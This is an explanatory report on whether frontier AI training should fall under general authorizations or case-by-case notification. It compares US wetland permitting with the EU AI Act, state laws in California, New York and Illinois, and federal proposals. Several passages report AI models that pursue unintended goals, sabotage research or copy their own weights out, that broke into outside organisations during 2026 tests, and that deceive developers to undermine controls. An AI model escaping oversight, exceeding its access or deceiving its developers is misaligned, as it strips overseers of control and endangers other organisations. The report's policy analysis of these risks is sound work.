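# General authorizations versus case-by-case notification for frontier AI training

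## How does a general authorization differ from case-by-case notification?

A general authorization is a standing permission that a regulator issues in advance to everyone in a category, and anyone in that category may use it by meeting its published conditions. Under case-by-case notification, people must report each planned activity before it starts, so that the regulator can object, add conditions or ask for more information. Environmental agencies in the United States have used both for decades. Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI training, the computation that produces the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

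Suppose a company plans to spend three months training a large AI model. If the law exempts the activity, the company may start at any time, and no regulator has grounds to ask about it. Under a general authorization, the government publishes conditions, such as guarding the finished model against theft and testing it for dangerous abilities. The company decides for itself that it complies (lawyers call this self-certification) and starts, and the regulator may never learn that the run took place. Under a notification duty, the company sends the regulator a description of the run and waits, perhaps for thirty days. If it hears nothing, it may begin. Under a licence, the company applies, answers questions, perhaps changes its plans, and cannot begin until an official approves this particular run, however long that takes. Under a prohibition, the company may not do the run and cannot apply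 for permission. The conditions and the thirty days are illustrative, but real permit systems contain all five arrangements.

### One line from exemption to prohibition

*The Permit Power Revisited*, by the American law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl (2016), places these arrangements on a spectrum from general to specific permits, with exemptions beyond the general end and prohibitions beyond the specific end. It defines a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, open to review in court, to do something that a statute would otherwise forbid. At the general end, an activity is "permitted until prohibited", so anyone in the category may go ahead unless the agency withdraws its approval. At the specific end, it is "prohibited until permitted", so nobody may go ahead until the agency has approved that one project.

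*The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, Biber and Ruhl's summary for general readers, gives examples from both ends of the range between general and case-by-case permits. At the general end, the US Army Corps of Engineers (the Army Corps), which issues permits for filling wetlands and streams, lets people fill wetlands in certain circumstances without filing any paperwork. The approval process for the Keystone XL oil pipeline is at the other end. A single programme can also cover several points on this range. The Army Corps issues general permits for work that does minimal harm and individual permits for projects that do more, according to its *Obtain a Permit*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can veto a fill permit and so prohibit the project, as Gerrish (2023) explains in *The Case for Vetoing General Permits under Section 404(c)*.

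Biber and Ruhl concede that a general permit requiring no notice is, in practice, more or less the same as an exemption. Legally, however, an agency can withdraw a general permit from a particular user or tighten its terms with new reporting duties or closer scrutiny. It cannot bring a single worrying project back under regulation if an exemption covers it. A general authorization for AI training would therefore let a regulator intervene in ways an exemption would not, even if a developer starting a run noticed no difference.

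Several features of a permitting system change together as it moves from general toward specific permits, including who starts the process. An agency issues a general permit on its own initiative, with no particular applicant in mind, whereas a specific permit begins with an application.

General and specific permits also differ in who judges harm and when. For a general permit, the agency assesses a whole category of activities in advance. It usually has to find that the activities are unlikely to cause significant harm, take public comments, and defend the result if someone sues. After that, each user judges its own case. For specific permits, the agency at first sets up little more than a procedure, and its staff assess harm each time an application arrives. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses much the same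 spectrum. Its *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) concludes that general permits cost an agency a lot at the design stage and less afterwards, while the reverse is true of specific permits. If the agency misjudges the category covered by a general permit, the mistake affects every user of that permit.

The two approaches also give the agency different information. Officials learn from applications for specific permits who is doing what and where, and they can add up the applications to see how widespread an impact has become. Biber and Ruhl point out that under a general permit with no reporting duty, officials don't know who is using the permit and therefore whom to investigate. ACUS accordingly lists a need for detailed information or close monitoring among the reasons to move toward specific permits.

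Outsiders have the fewest ways to contest a project under the most general permits. The public can comment on a general permit, and challenge it in court, when the agency issues it, but individual uses after that mostly go unnoticed. Under EPA's water pollution programme, any interested person may ask the agency to require an individual permit for a particular project, but Biber and Ruhl doubt that this helps much, because people would first have to check regularly through the notices that users file. With a specific permit, the public can normally comment on the project itself, and opponents can challenge the agency's formal decision in court.

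An agency can increase some of these features gradually, such as paperwork or staff time, but others take effect all at once. If officials start to examine and approve each use of a general permit, a court may conclude that they are making individual decisions and hold them to the procedures for those. An agency that designs a light notice duty may therefore be unable to keep it light. EPA faced a version of this problem when it regulated small cities' storm sewers through general permits. In 2003 a federal appeals court found that the rules gave the public too little notice and too little opportunity to request a hearing, and that EPA had failed to require regulators to review the pollution controls at each sewer system. EPA (2016) did not publish its proposal to change those rules until January 2016.

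### Three settings of a notification duty

Notification lies between the two ends. Its position depends on whether the developer must wait, whether the regulator can refuse, and whether silence counts as consent, so regimes called notification can differ considerably.

| Form of the duty | Must the developer wait? | Can the regulator say no? | Does silence mean consent? | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
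| Bare registration | No | No | Consent plays no part | Self-certified general authorization |
| Notice of intent | No | Yes, by halting the activity | Yes | General authorization |
| Notice with a deadline | Yes, for a fixed period | Yes, within the period | Yes | The middle of the line |
| Notice with express approval | Yes, until the answer comes | Yes | No | Licence |

Under bare registration, the regulator learns that a training run is happening but has no way to intervene, so it falls short of full case-by-case notification. Biber and Ruhl use "notice of intent" for a system in which the user files and proceeds unless the agency steps in. The Army Corps' pre-construction notification, an advance notice that some of its wetland permits require, mostly follows the deadline model. ACUS notes that the Corps may demand detailed plans for repairing the damage and that for some permits the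 builder may have to wait for direct authorization. These are still general permits, since they cover a whole category of activity and skip much of the review that an individual permit involves. A regulator can therefore require notice under a general authorization, and the main choice is between standing permissions that developers apply to themselves and systems in which an official learns of each run in time to act.

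How much each setting matters depends on the activity. A bulldozer can fill a small marsh in a day, so a power to halt the work is worth little without a waiting period. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so a regulator with only a halting power would still have time to use it, provided it received and read the notice at the start. When the regulator is short of staff, a rule that treats silence as consent lets runs go ahead without review, while a rule that doesn't leaves developers waiting for an answer. In choosing a point on the line, Biber and Ruhl look mainly at how much harm an activity can do and how much one instance differs from the next.

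### Epstein's complaint about the permit power

Case-by-case permits give officials the most information and also the most power over applicants. In 1995 the legal scholar Richard Epstein attacked what he called the permit power, under which a legislature forbids an activity and then lets an agency allow it on terms of the agency's choosing. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl 2014), the longer original of their 2016 article, quotes his verdict that this is "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power within a legal system" and, in operation, a "racket". According to a reader's reconstruction of the argument on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, government has an incentive to forbid everything so that it can then allow whatever it prefers. A company that cannot begin without approval is also badly placed to refuse what an official asks for in return, even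 if the request is unrelated to the risk.

Biber and Ruhl agree with Epstein that the permit power is vast, ripe for abuse and mostly ignored by scholars. They reject the rest of his account as a caricature because it treats all permits as specific permits. General permits, they argue, avoid much of what he objected to. The conditions are public and the same for everyone, so officials have little to bargain over, and a user who meets them has legal protection. General permits also lower the fixed costs of getting permission, which otherwise favour established firms that have learned the process and already hold the data.

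That answer is only partial, because officials still exercise discretion when they draft a general permit. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accept Biber and Ruhl's case in theory but hold that agencies such as the Army Corps "often abuse general permits" in practice. They argue that broad permits save the Corps staff and money and reduce political conflict over its wetland programme, while environmental groups have the resources to challenge only some of them in court. Two of the three worked for an environmental advocacy group, so this is an opponent's account, but Biber and Ruhl also warn that political resistance can lead an agency to use general permits to lower its standards. Moving from case-by-case review towards general permits reduces the risk Epstein feared, that officials will pressure applicants, but increases the risk Sapp and colleagues fear, that officials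 will allow harmful activity. A regulator of AI training would face the same trade-off.

### Frontier training runs and why they can be dangerous early

A training run is the computation in which a developer produces an AI model. The model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Computers feed it text and other data, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The final weights are the model, and anyone with a copy of them and the necessary hardware can use it.

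Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) put most of the largest publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP and some recent ones above 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion), but notes that developers often don't disclose exact figures. The largest known run at that time was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

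Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center...*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by the end of 2027. Runs that were once exceptional become routine at that pace. Companies use this capacity for experiments as well as for a product's final training run, so any duty that applies to "each run" has to specify which computations count.

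Safety researchers reserve the word "frontier" for models that are risky as well as large. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The definition includes "could" because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, and many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a given model has them. The paper suggests the amount of computation used in training as a first filter, and lists both registration and licensing as options for governments.

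A dangerous run, then, is one whose model could cause severe harm through release, theft, misuse, or its own actions during testing and internal use. Only the first requires public access. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes the others. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about, and the model itself may pursue goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. METR thinks the model could act this way even during training.

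Companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release, and OpenAI did so with GPT-4 for roughly six months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes policymakers and the public as ill-equipped to govern the risks from internal use because they lack visibility into it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was among those that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal security test, as Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic said safety testing comes before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of", according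 to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

All this favours imposing a legal duty before the training run, since training is harder to undo than release. METR observes that a company can switch off a public service, but once the weights exist somebody can steal them, even if all training stops. But before a run there is no finished model to test, so the regulator has to judge from a notice that can describe the planned computation, the security around it and the developer's forecast of what the model will be able to do.

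Wetlands are the test case for this choice because the Army Corps has used general and individual permits side by side for decades under one statute, the Clean Water Act, which leaves a long record of how builders and officials behave under each. Congress added general permits to the act in 1977, according to *Federal Wetlands Law Permits Under §404*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Corps of Engineers' Nationwide Permits Program* reports that general permits made up more than 97% of the Corps' regulatory workload around 2017, and individual review made up the rest.

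## What must frontier AI developers tell governments, and when?

A government can learn about a frontier model before training starts, when the training computation crosses a legal threshold, shortly before release, or after an accident. The earlier officials learn of it, the more they can prevent. Most American and European rules binding developers in December 2026 apply at release or after an accident. Most also rely on self-certification, in which the developer writes its own safety plan and judges its own compliance.

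### Before training starts

The United States briefly had a duty of this kind. Under President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, companies had to report to the federal government on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including runs that they were still planning. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sorts the duties that companies faced at that point into four groups. They had to notify the government before a frontier run, describe the security protecting it, report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and share the results of safety tests. (The initials in the title belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which are Belfield's models for AI.)

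The 2023 order thus required only registration. Belfield still treats early notice as a real change, because governments had previously learned about new models only when companies announced them or chose to tell governments in advance. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a similar requirement.

New York will soon have a narrower requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. One section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office. Because the section covers development, a large developer that trains a frontier model in New York will need a statement before it has a product to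 sell.

However, each company files a single statement that covers all its training runs. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially. The office will therefore know which companies train frontier models in the state, but not when their next runs begin. The section lets the office decide what the statement must contain, so the office could in principle ask about planned runs, but a company's plans will change many times in two years.

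### When a model will cross the European threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the earliest trigger of any rule now in force. It defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that could do large-scale harm and whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

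*Article 52*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the developer to notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Because a company has to reserve months of computing capacity in advance and can work out the total computation from its plans, notice can be due before training begins.

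In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate the total computation before they start the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. Smaller experiments may come before that run, and fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) may follow it. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it falls short, the developer has to keep tracking its actual and expected computation and notify the Commission when the forecast changes. Later work by the same developer counts as part of the same model's life, so the developer normally files one notice per model, however many further runs go into it.

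This does not guarantee that the Commission hears before training starts. A company that makes its estimate two months ahead should notify well before the run. Another might finish its estimate the day before training starts, with most of the two weeks left to notify, and only the words "without delay" would press it to file sooner. The guidelines also do not bind developers. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

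The notice must give the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer arrived at it. It does not have to cover the security of the weights or the abilities the developer expects the model to have. The Commission asks for much more from a developer that disputes the classification by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk. That developer should supply forecast test scores and is strongly advised to describe the model's design, its training data and the tools it will use. The most informative notices will therefore tend to come from developers that dispute the classification. The dispute does not suspend their duties, and the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason to drop a model from the class.

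After notifying, the developer may train without waiting for an answer. The Commission's powers concern the market. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company ignores such a request or refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model, the Commission may fine it under *Article 101* up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported that month. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission may classify the model on its own initiative and fine the company. None of these provisions expressly lets the Commission stop a training run.

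The Act also has a gap around models that never reach customers. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, interprets the Act as regulating only models placed on the EU market. The guidelines, however, treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run and expect developers to manage its risks from then on. These positions are compatible when a company trains a model that it plans to sell in Europe. But a company that has not yet decided whether to do so, or that means to keep the model for its own researchers, could argue that it owes no notice at all.

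### Before release

California's law is the clearest example of self-certification. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for dangerous abilities, respond to them, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use. No official approves the framework, and developers may redact parts of it to protect trade secrets or security.

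The law also requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. State officials may thus read about a model on the same day as the public, and the developer does not need the state's approval to deploy it. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties afterwards if the developer breaks the law, including by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

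"Deploy" in SB 53 means giving the model to a third party, so months of internal use don't trigger the report. During that period, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. American law rarely gives officials regular information about models that nobody outside the company can use, though here the information is the developer's own conclusions.

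New York's act was originally stricter than California's, but amendments brought the two closer. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", so she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. The final act gives the Department of Financial Services wide powers to write and enforce further rules, so the requirements could grow without a new statute.

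Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when it approved S.B. 315 in 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, Illinois requires developers to have outside evaluators assess their models. The California and New York legislatures considered the same requirement but removed it. Outside evaluation reduces the reliance on self-certification, but it doesn't give government officials the decision, and CSIS classes all three laws as light-touch regulation. CSIS finds that all three require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. Advance notice of training is not among these shared requirements.

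Formal federal rules require less of developers than state rules do. CSIS traces the current federal policy to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then considered requiring government review before release, but Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June, made it voluntary. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the order lets developers give the government a covered model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before the planned release. The order gives officials no power to reject a model. Separately, five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreements for testing before release with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's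 evaluation body.

Practice departed from the written rules within weeks. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, for everyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic had to withdraw both models altogether and could restore them only on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal regulation, goes further in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describing the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

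The full title of the Lawfare analysis calls this a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System", which seems a fair description of the result for the largest developers. An official can refuse them, and they would be unwise to go ahead without an answer. But an ordinary licence has published conditions and an application procedure, whereas the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. This is close to what Epstein feared from the permit power, because a company cannot easily tell whether a request relates to the risk or to something else.

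The directive also came late, after Anthropic had finished training Mythos and Fable. It restricted who could use the models but did nothing about the risks that arise once the weights exist, such as theft or misuse inside the company.

### After an accident

Incident reports are a government's last chance to learn about a model, and their deadlines vary. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's act will allow 72 hours, which Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call a marked departure from California. In Europe, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act sets deadlines by severity.

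The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Thieves could therefore copy all of a model's weights, and the developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt. In July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests. Those break-ins would also seem to fall outside the definition if nobody was injured and the models did not deceive their own developers.

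### Proposals that begin with notice of a run

Belfield's paper gives the fullest plan for involving the state earlier, at the start of training. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, much as they did under the 2023 order. As models become more capable, the regulator would start to require a risk assessment before each run. This could be a safety case, a structured argument that the activity is acceptably safe, which regulators already require from anyone who builds a nuclear power plant. For AI, it would cover the abilities the developer expects, the security of the weights and the plans for testing. Outside assessors could comment on the assessment or carry it out themselves.

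In the last stage, the regulator approves or refuses each run, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Developers, who at first had to notify the government, must now wait for approval, and a run does not go ahead unless officials are satisfied that its risks are low enough. To enforce the plan, Belfield proposes that governments let only companies that accept oversight accumulate the huge numbers of advanced chips that a frontier run needs, and that auditors check data centres for undeclared runs.

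Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already plan such runs carefully and assess the risks themselves, and because only a few companies can afford them, "only once or twice a year". The premise that these runs are rare is weaker than it was in 2024. Lee's forecast for Microsoft's Wisconsin site implies capacity for about 45 runs a month at 10^26 FLOP, using Belfield's figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Companies may prefer to use that capacity for a few far larger runs, and Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only the frontier. If the threshold stayed the same, a regulator with pre-approval powers could face a queue of runs awaiting approval.

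Others would start with a development licence, the stricter of the two options that Anderljung and colleagues listed. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposed licences for training powerful models. Belfield's route would also lead to licensing, but more slowly, which gives officials time to learn what a worrying application looks like before they have to rule on one. In the early years, however, training runs would go ahead whatever the notices contained.

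### The federal proposals of 2026

The bills and blueprints that circulated in Washington in 2026 mostly do not regulate training. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, unveiled in July, would make the June order's voluntary access mandatory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. They would also have to enter it in a public registry. A developer that failed to provide access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

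The NSA would share guidance with the developer, which could ignore it. King & Spalding's lawyers note that the bill does not require testing to finish before release, or specify what happens if the 21 days run out before testing is finished. The developer would therefore have to notify the government and wait, but the government could not refuse the release. The lawyers thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of this Congress.

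OpenAI proposed something close to this a month earlier in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Once CAISI has the staff and computing capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. If it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Army Corps' pre-construction notification has the same kind of default, but the Corps can refuse within its deadline.

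OpenAI argues that a gatekeeper could delay useful products and that a new institution should not take on more than it can handle. These arguments have some force, but OpenAI stands to gain from a weak reviewer. The blueprint also recommends periodic outside assessments that would cover powerful models in internal use, which evaluations before release would miss.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, builds on the state laws and adds more supervision. Like New York's act, it would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which this bill would require it to renew every year. The statement would list the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not its planned training runs. A new company also would not have to register until after it had begun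 training, because it becomes a frontier developer only by starting to train a frontier model, and the duty to register begins 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer.

The rest of the bill follows California's pattern, in which developers write their own framework and report when they release a model. However, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and developers would need an annual independent audit. The biggest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safety measures are adequate and report at least every six months. Developers themselves would not need a licence. They would have to report incidents within 72 hours, including any theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt.

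The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model upon finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No American statute now gives this power over frontier AI. The Secretary could use it to stop a training run, but it is less certain how much the Secretary would know at the time. Without notice of each run, the Secretary would depend on incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal use and the verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. But only the largest developers would have a verifier, and a run that lasts a few months could begin and end between two of its regular reports.

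ARI's blueprint would deal with this problem by placing officials inside the companies. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. ARI objects that the state laws let developers define safety for themselves, since a company can comply by faithfully following a poor framework. Under its plan, a federal regulator would set binding standards, and government examiners would test models and inspect safety practices continuously, following the Federal Reserve's approach to supervising the largest banks.

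Developers would file quarterly reports on how far AI is automating their own research. In an emergency, the government could halt development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The plan would not require developers to notify the government before each training run. Each developer's framework would have to state when it will alert federal authorities. Examiners with standing access might well learn of a large run in advance, but the plan does not depend on this.

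### Which rules require notice before training?

No American or European rule in force in December 2026 reliably requires a developer to tell officials about a particular training run before it starts, and none requires permission to begin. The EU's AI Act comes closest. A developer that plans early and intends to sell the model in Europe will often notify officials before training, but the two-week deadline can fall after the run has begun. From January 2027, New York will require developers to file before training, but the filing won't identify particular runs. Among the proposals, only Belfield's plan and the development licences would give officials both advance notice of a run and the power to refuse it.

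| Rule or proposal | Status, December 2026 | When officials learn | What the developer must do | Can the state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | While a run is planned or under way | Notify | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notify | Not the training; it can restrict or recall the model |
| California SB 53 | In force | At release, quarterly on internal use, and after incidents | Certify itself | No |
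| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | At registration, and within 72 hours of an incident | Register, then certify itself | Not run by run |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Enacted | Much as in California | Certify itself, with an outside evaluation | No |
| US order of June 2026 | In force | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing; access is voluntary | No |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | In use | Around release | Wait, if told to | Yes, for release |
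| Belfield's staged plan | Proposal | Before each frontier run | Notify at first, later wait | Yes, in the last stage |
| Development licence | Proposal | Before training | Wait | Yes |
| Secure AI Act | Bill | At least 21 days before release | Give access and wait | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | At yearly registration, at release, and after incidents | Register and certify itself, with audits | Only by emergency order, which can halt training |
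| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Before release | Wait for the evaluation or the deadline | No |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | Through continuous examination | Meet federal standards | Only by emergency order, which can halt training |

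## How do general wetland permits work?

To put a road or a house on a marsh, a builder usually has to raise the ground with soil or rock, which destroys that part of the marsh. The Clean Water Act forbids this without the Army's permission if the marsh counts among the "waters of the United States", a legal category that includes many rivers, lakes and wetlands, but not all wetlands. Section 404 of the act (*Permits for dredged or fill material* in the U.S. Code) lets the Secretary of the Army grant permission through the Army Corps of Engineers.

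The ordinary route is an individual permit. Within 15 days of receiving a complete application, the Army Corps must publish a notice, and the public has an opportunity for a hearing. Congress exempted some work, including normal farming, the upkeep of dams and levees, and farm or forest roads built to minimize harm to the water. An exemption does not apply if the work is meant to put a wetland to a new use and may impair the flow of water or reduce its extent. A farmer can therefore keep ploughing an existing field without a permit but needs one to dyke off a marsh and turn it into a new field.

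### The legal test for a general permit

Before issuing a general permit under Section 404(e), the Army Corps must give public notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It must also find that the activities the permit covers are similar in nature and will do only minimal environmental harm, both individually and together. A general permit can last at most five years, and the Corps can revoke it sooner if it finds that the activities are harming the environment or that individual permits would suit them better.

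Congress did not set a numerical limit for "minimal", so the Army Corps sets its own by capping the area that a project may destroy, commonly at half an acre. The Corps interprets "similar" broadly. Permit 39, for commercial and institutional buildings, covers restaurants, hospitals and churches, and its examples now include data centres for artificial intelligence.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reads "together" more narrowly. In its *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026), a permit's cumulative effect is the harm from all activities under that permit, in a particular region, while the permit is in force. Harm from earlier versions of the permit, other permits and unregulated work belongs to the "environmental baseline", the existing state of the region. The Army Corps does consider the baseline, since the same new loss matters more where little wetland is left. But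 its finding concerns only what one permit adds in at most five years. A region could lose a little wetland under each of several permits, in one five-year period after another, and the Army Corps could still find each permit's effect minimal.

### What headquarters and the regions decide

The Army Corps first issued nationwide permits in 1977. It published the current set, 56 renewed permits and a new one for work that helps fish get past obstacles, on 8 January 2026, after a 30-day public comment period the previous summer. All 57 took effect on 15 March 2026 and expire on 15 March 2031. They cover activities as small as mooring a single boat and as large as surface coal mining. Across the set, 32 general conditions address matters such as fish spawning areas, erosion and endangered species.

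Headquarters writes a decision document for each permit, which contains the environmental assessment and the finding of minimal harm. The finding is based on forecasts. For permit 12, which covers oil and gas pipelines, headquarters expects 3,700 uses a year. Over five years, that would be 18,500 uses directly affecting about 1,500 acres, or less than a tenth of an acre per use. These figures appear in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in July with four other environmental groups to have the permit struck down. The groups object that the Army Corps will make no other assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act for any of the 18,500 uses.

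The permits then pass to the Army Corps' eight regional divisions, which oversee 39 district offices. A division engineer can add regional conditions that tighten a permit but not ones that loosen it. These might ban work in certain months or require notice where the permit does not. The engineer can also suspend or revoke a nationwide permit within the region. A state can refuse to certify that a permit protects its water quality, and a builder whose work would discharge material into the water must then obtain certification for the specific project.

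### Building without telling the Army Corps

Many permits are "non-reporting", meaning builders certify their own compliance and need not give notice. Examples are permit 10, for non-commercial mooring buoys, and permit 35, for dredging existing marina basins back to their old depth.

The general conditions can require notice even under a non-reporting permit. A private builder must notify the Army Corps if the work might affect an endangered species or a historic property. But a builder who doesn't know that an endangered mussel lives downstream would see no reason to file, and would go ahead believing that the permit covered the work.

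Builders may also ask for written confirmation when no rule requires it, which is useful if a lender or buyer wants proof that the work was legal. The Army Corps reviews about 25,000 required notices and voluntary requests a year.

### Notice and the 45-day clock

Other permits require a pre-construction notification, either for every project or only for those above a certain size. The builder must describe the work and its purpose, state how much wetland it will destroy, and list any other permits the project will use. The notification must also include a delineation, which is a survey marking the boundaries of the site's wetlands.

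The district engineer, the officer in charge of the local office, has 30 days to decide whether the notice is complete and may generally ask for missing information only once. The 45-day clock starts only when the Army Corps has a complete notice, so filing an incomplete one does not let the builder start sooner. If the 45 days pass without a written answer, the builder may start work, and the Army Corps can then withdraw the authorization only through a formal procedure.

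The builder cannot treat silence as consent and must wait for written approval if the work might affect an endangered species or a historic property, lies on a river that Congress has protected as wild and scenic, or would alter a levee or other structure that the Army Corps built. The builder also needs written approval for new mining at old coal sites under permit 49 and to exceed a permit's limits.

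These exceptions cover a good share of filings. In fiscal year 2024 the Army Corps completed more than 7,500 endangered-species consultations on notices and voluntary requests, most of them under standing regional agreements with the wildlife agencies. With about 25,000 filings a year, this suggests that the species rule alone may remove roughly three in ten from the default that silence counts as approval. It may also help explain why the average review took 55 days, which is longer than the deadline but far less than the 253 days for a standard individual permit.

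Permit 37 covers urgent repairs after floods and fires, among other work. If waiting would endanger life or cause serious loss of property or economic hardship, the work may start before the district engineer reviews it. The engineer decides afterwards whether to modify, suspend or revoke the authorization.

Few outsiders see a notice. The district must send it to wildlife and environmental agencies if the project would destroy more than half an acre, but this rule seldom applies because many of the permits do not allow losses above half an acre. The district must also consult the agencies on certain larger shoreline projects. The agencies then have 10 days to say they will comment and 15 more to do so. The Center for Biological Diversity complains that the public receives no notice at any point, and that the Army Corps does not publish which pipelines are using permit 12.

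### What the district engineer can do with a notice

A district engineer who finds that a project meets the terms of the permit should normally confirm that the permit covers it, so the engineer needs a reason to refuse. The reason can be that the harm would be more than minimal, or any "sufficient concerns for the environment or any other factor of the public interest", which gives the engineer wide discretion.

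The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) calls this power discretionary authority. It allows an engineer to add conditions to the authorization, or to suspend or revoke it, which forces the builder to apply for an individual permit. Engineers commonly add conditions, which might limit work to certain months, require particular construction methods, or make the builder replace the wetland.

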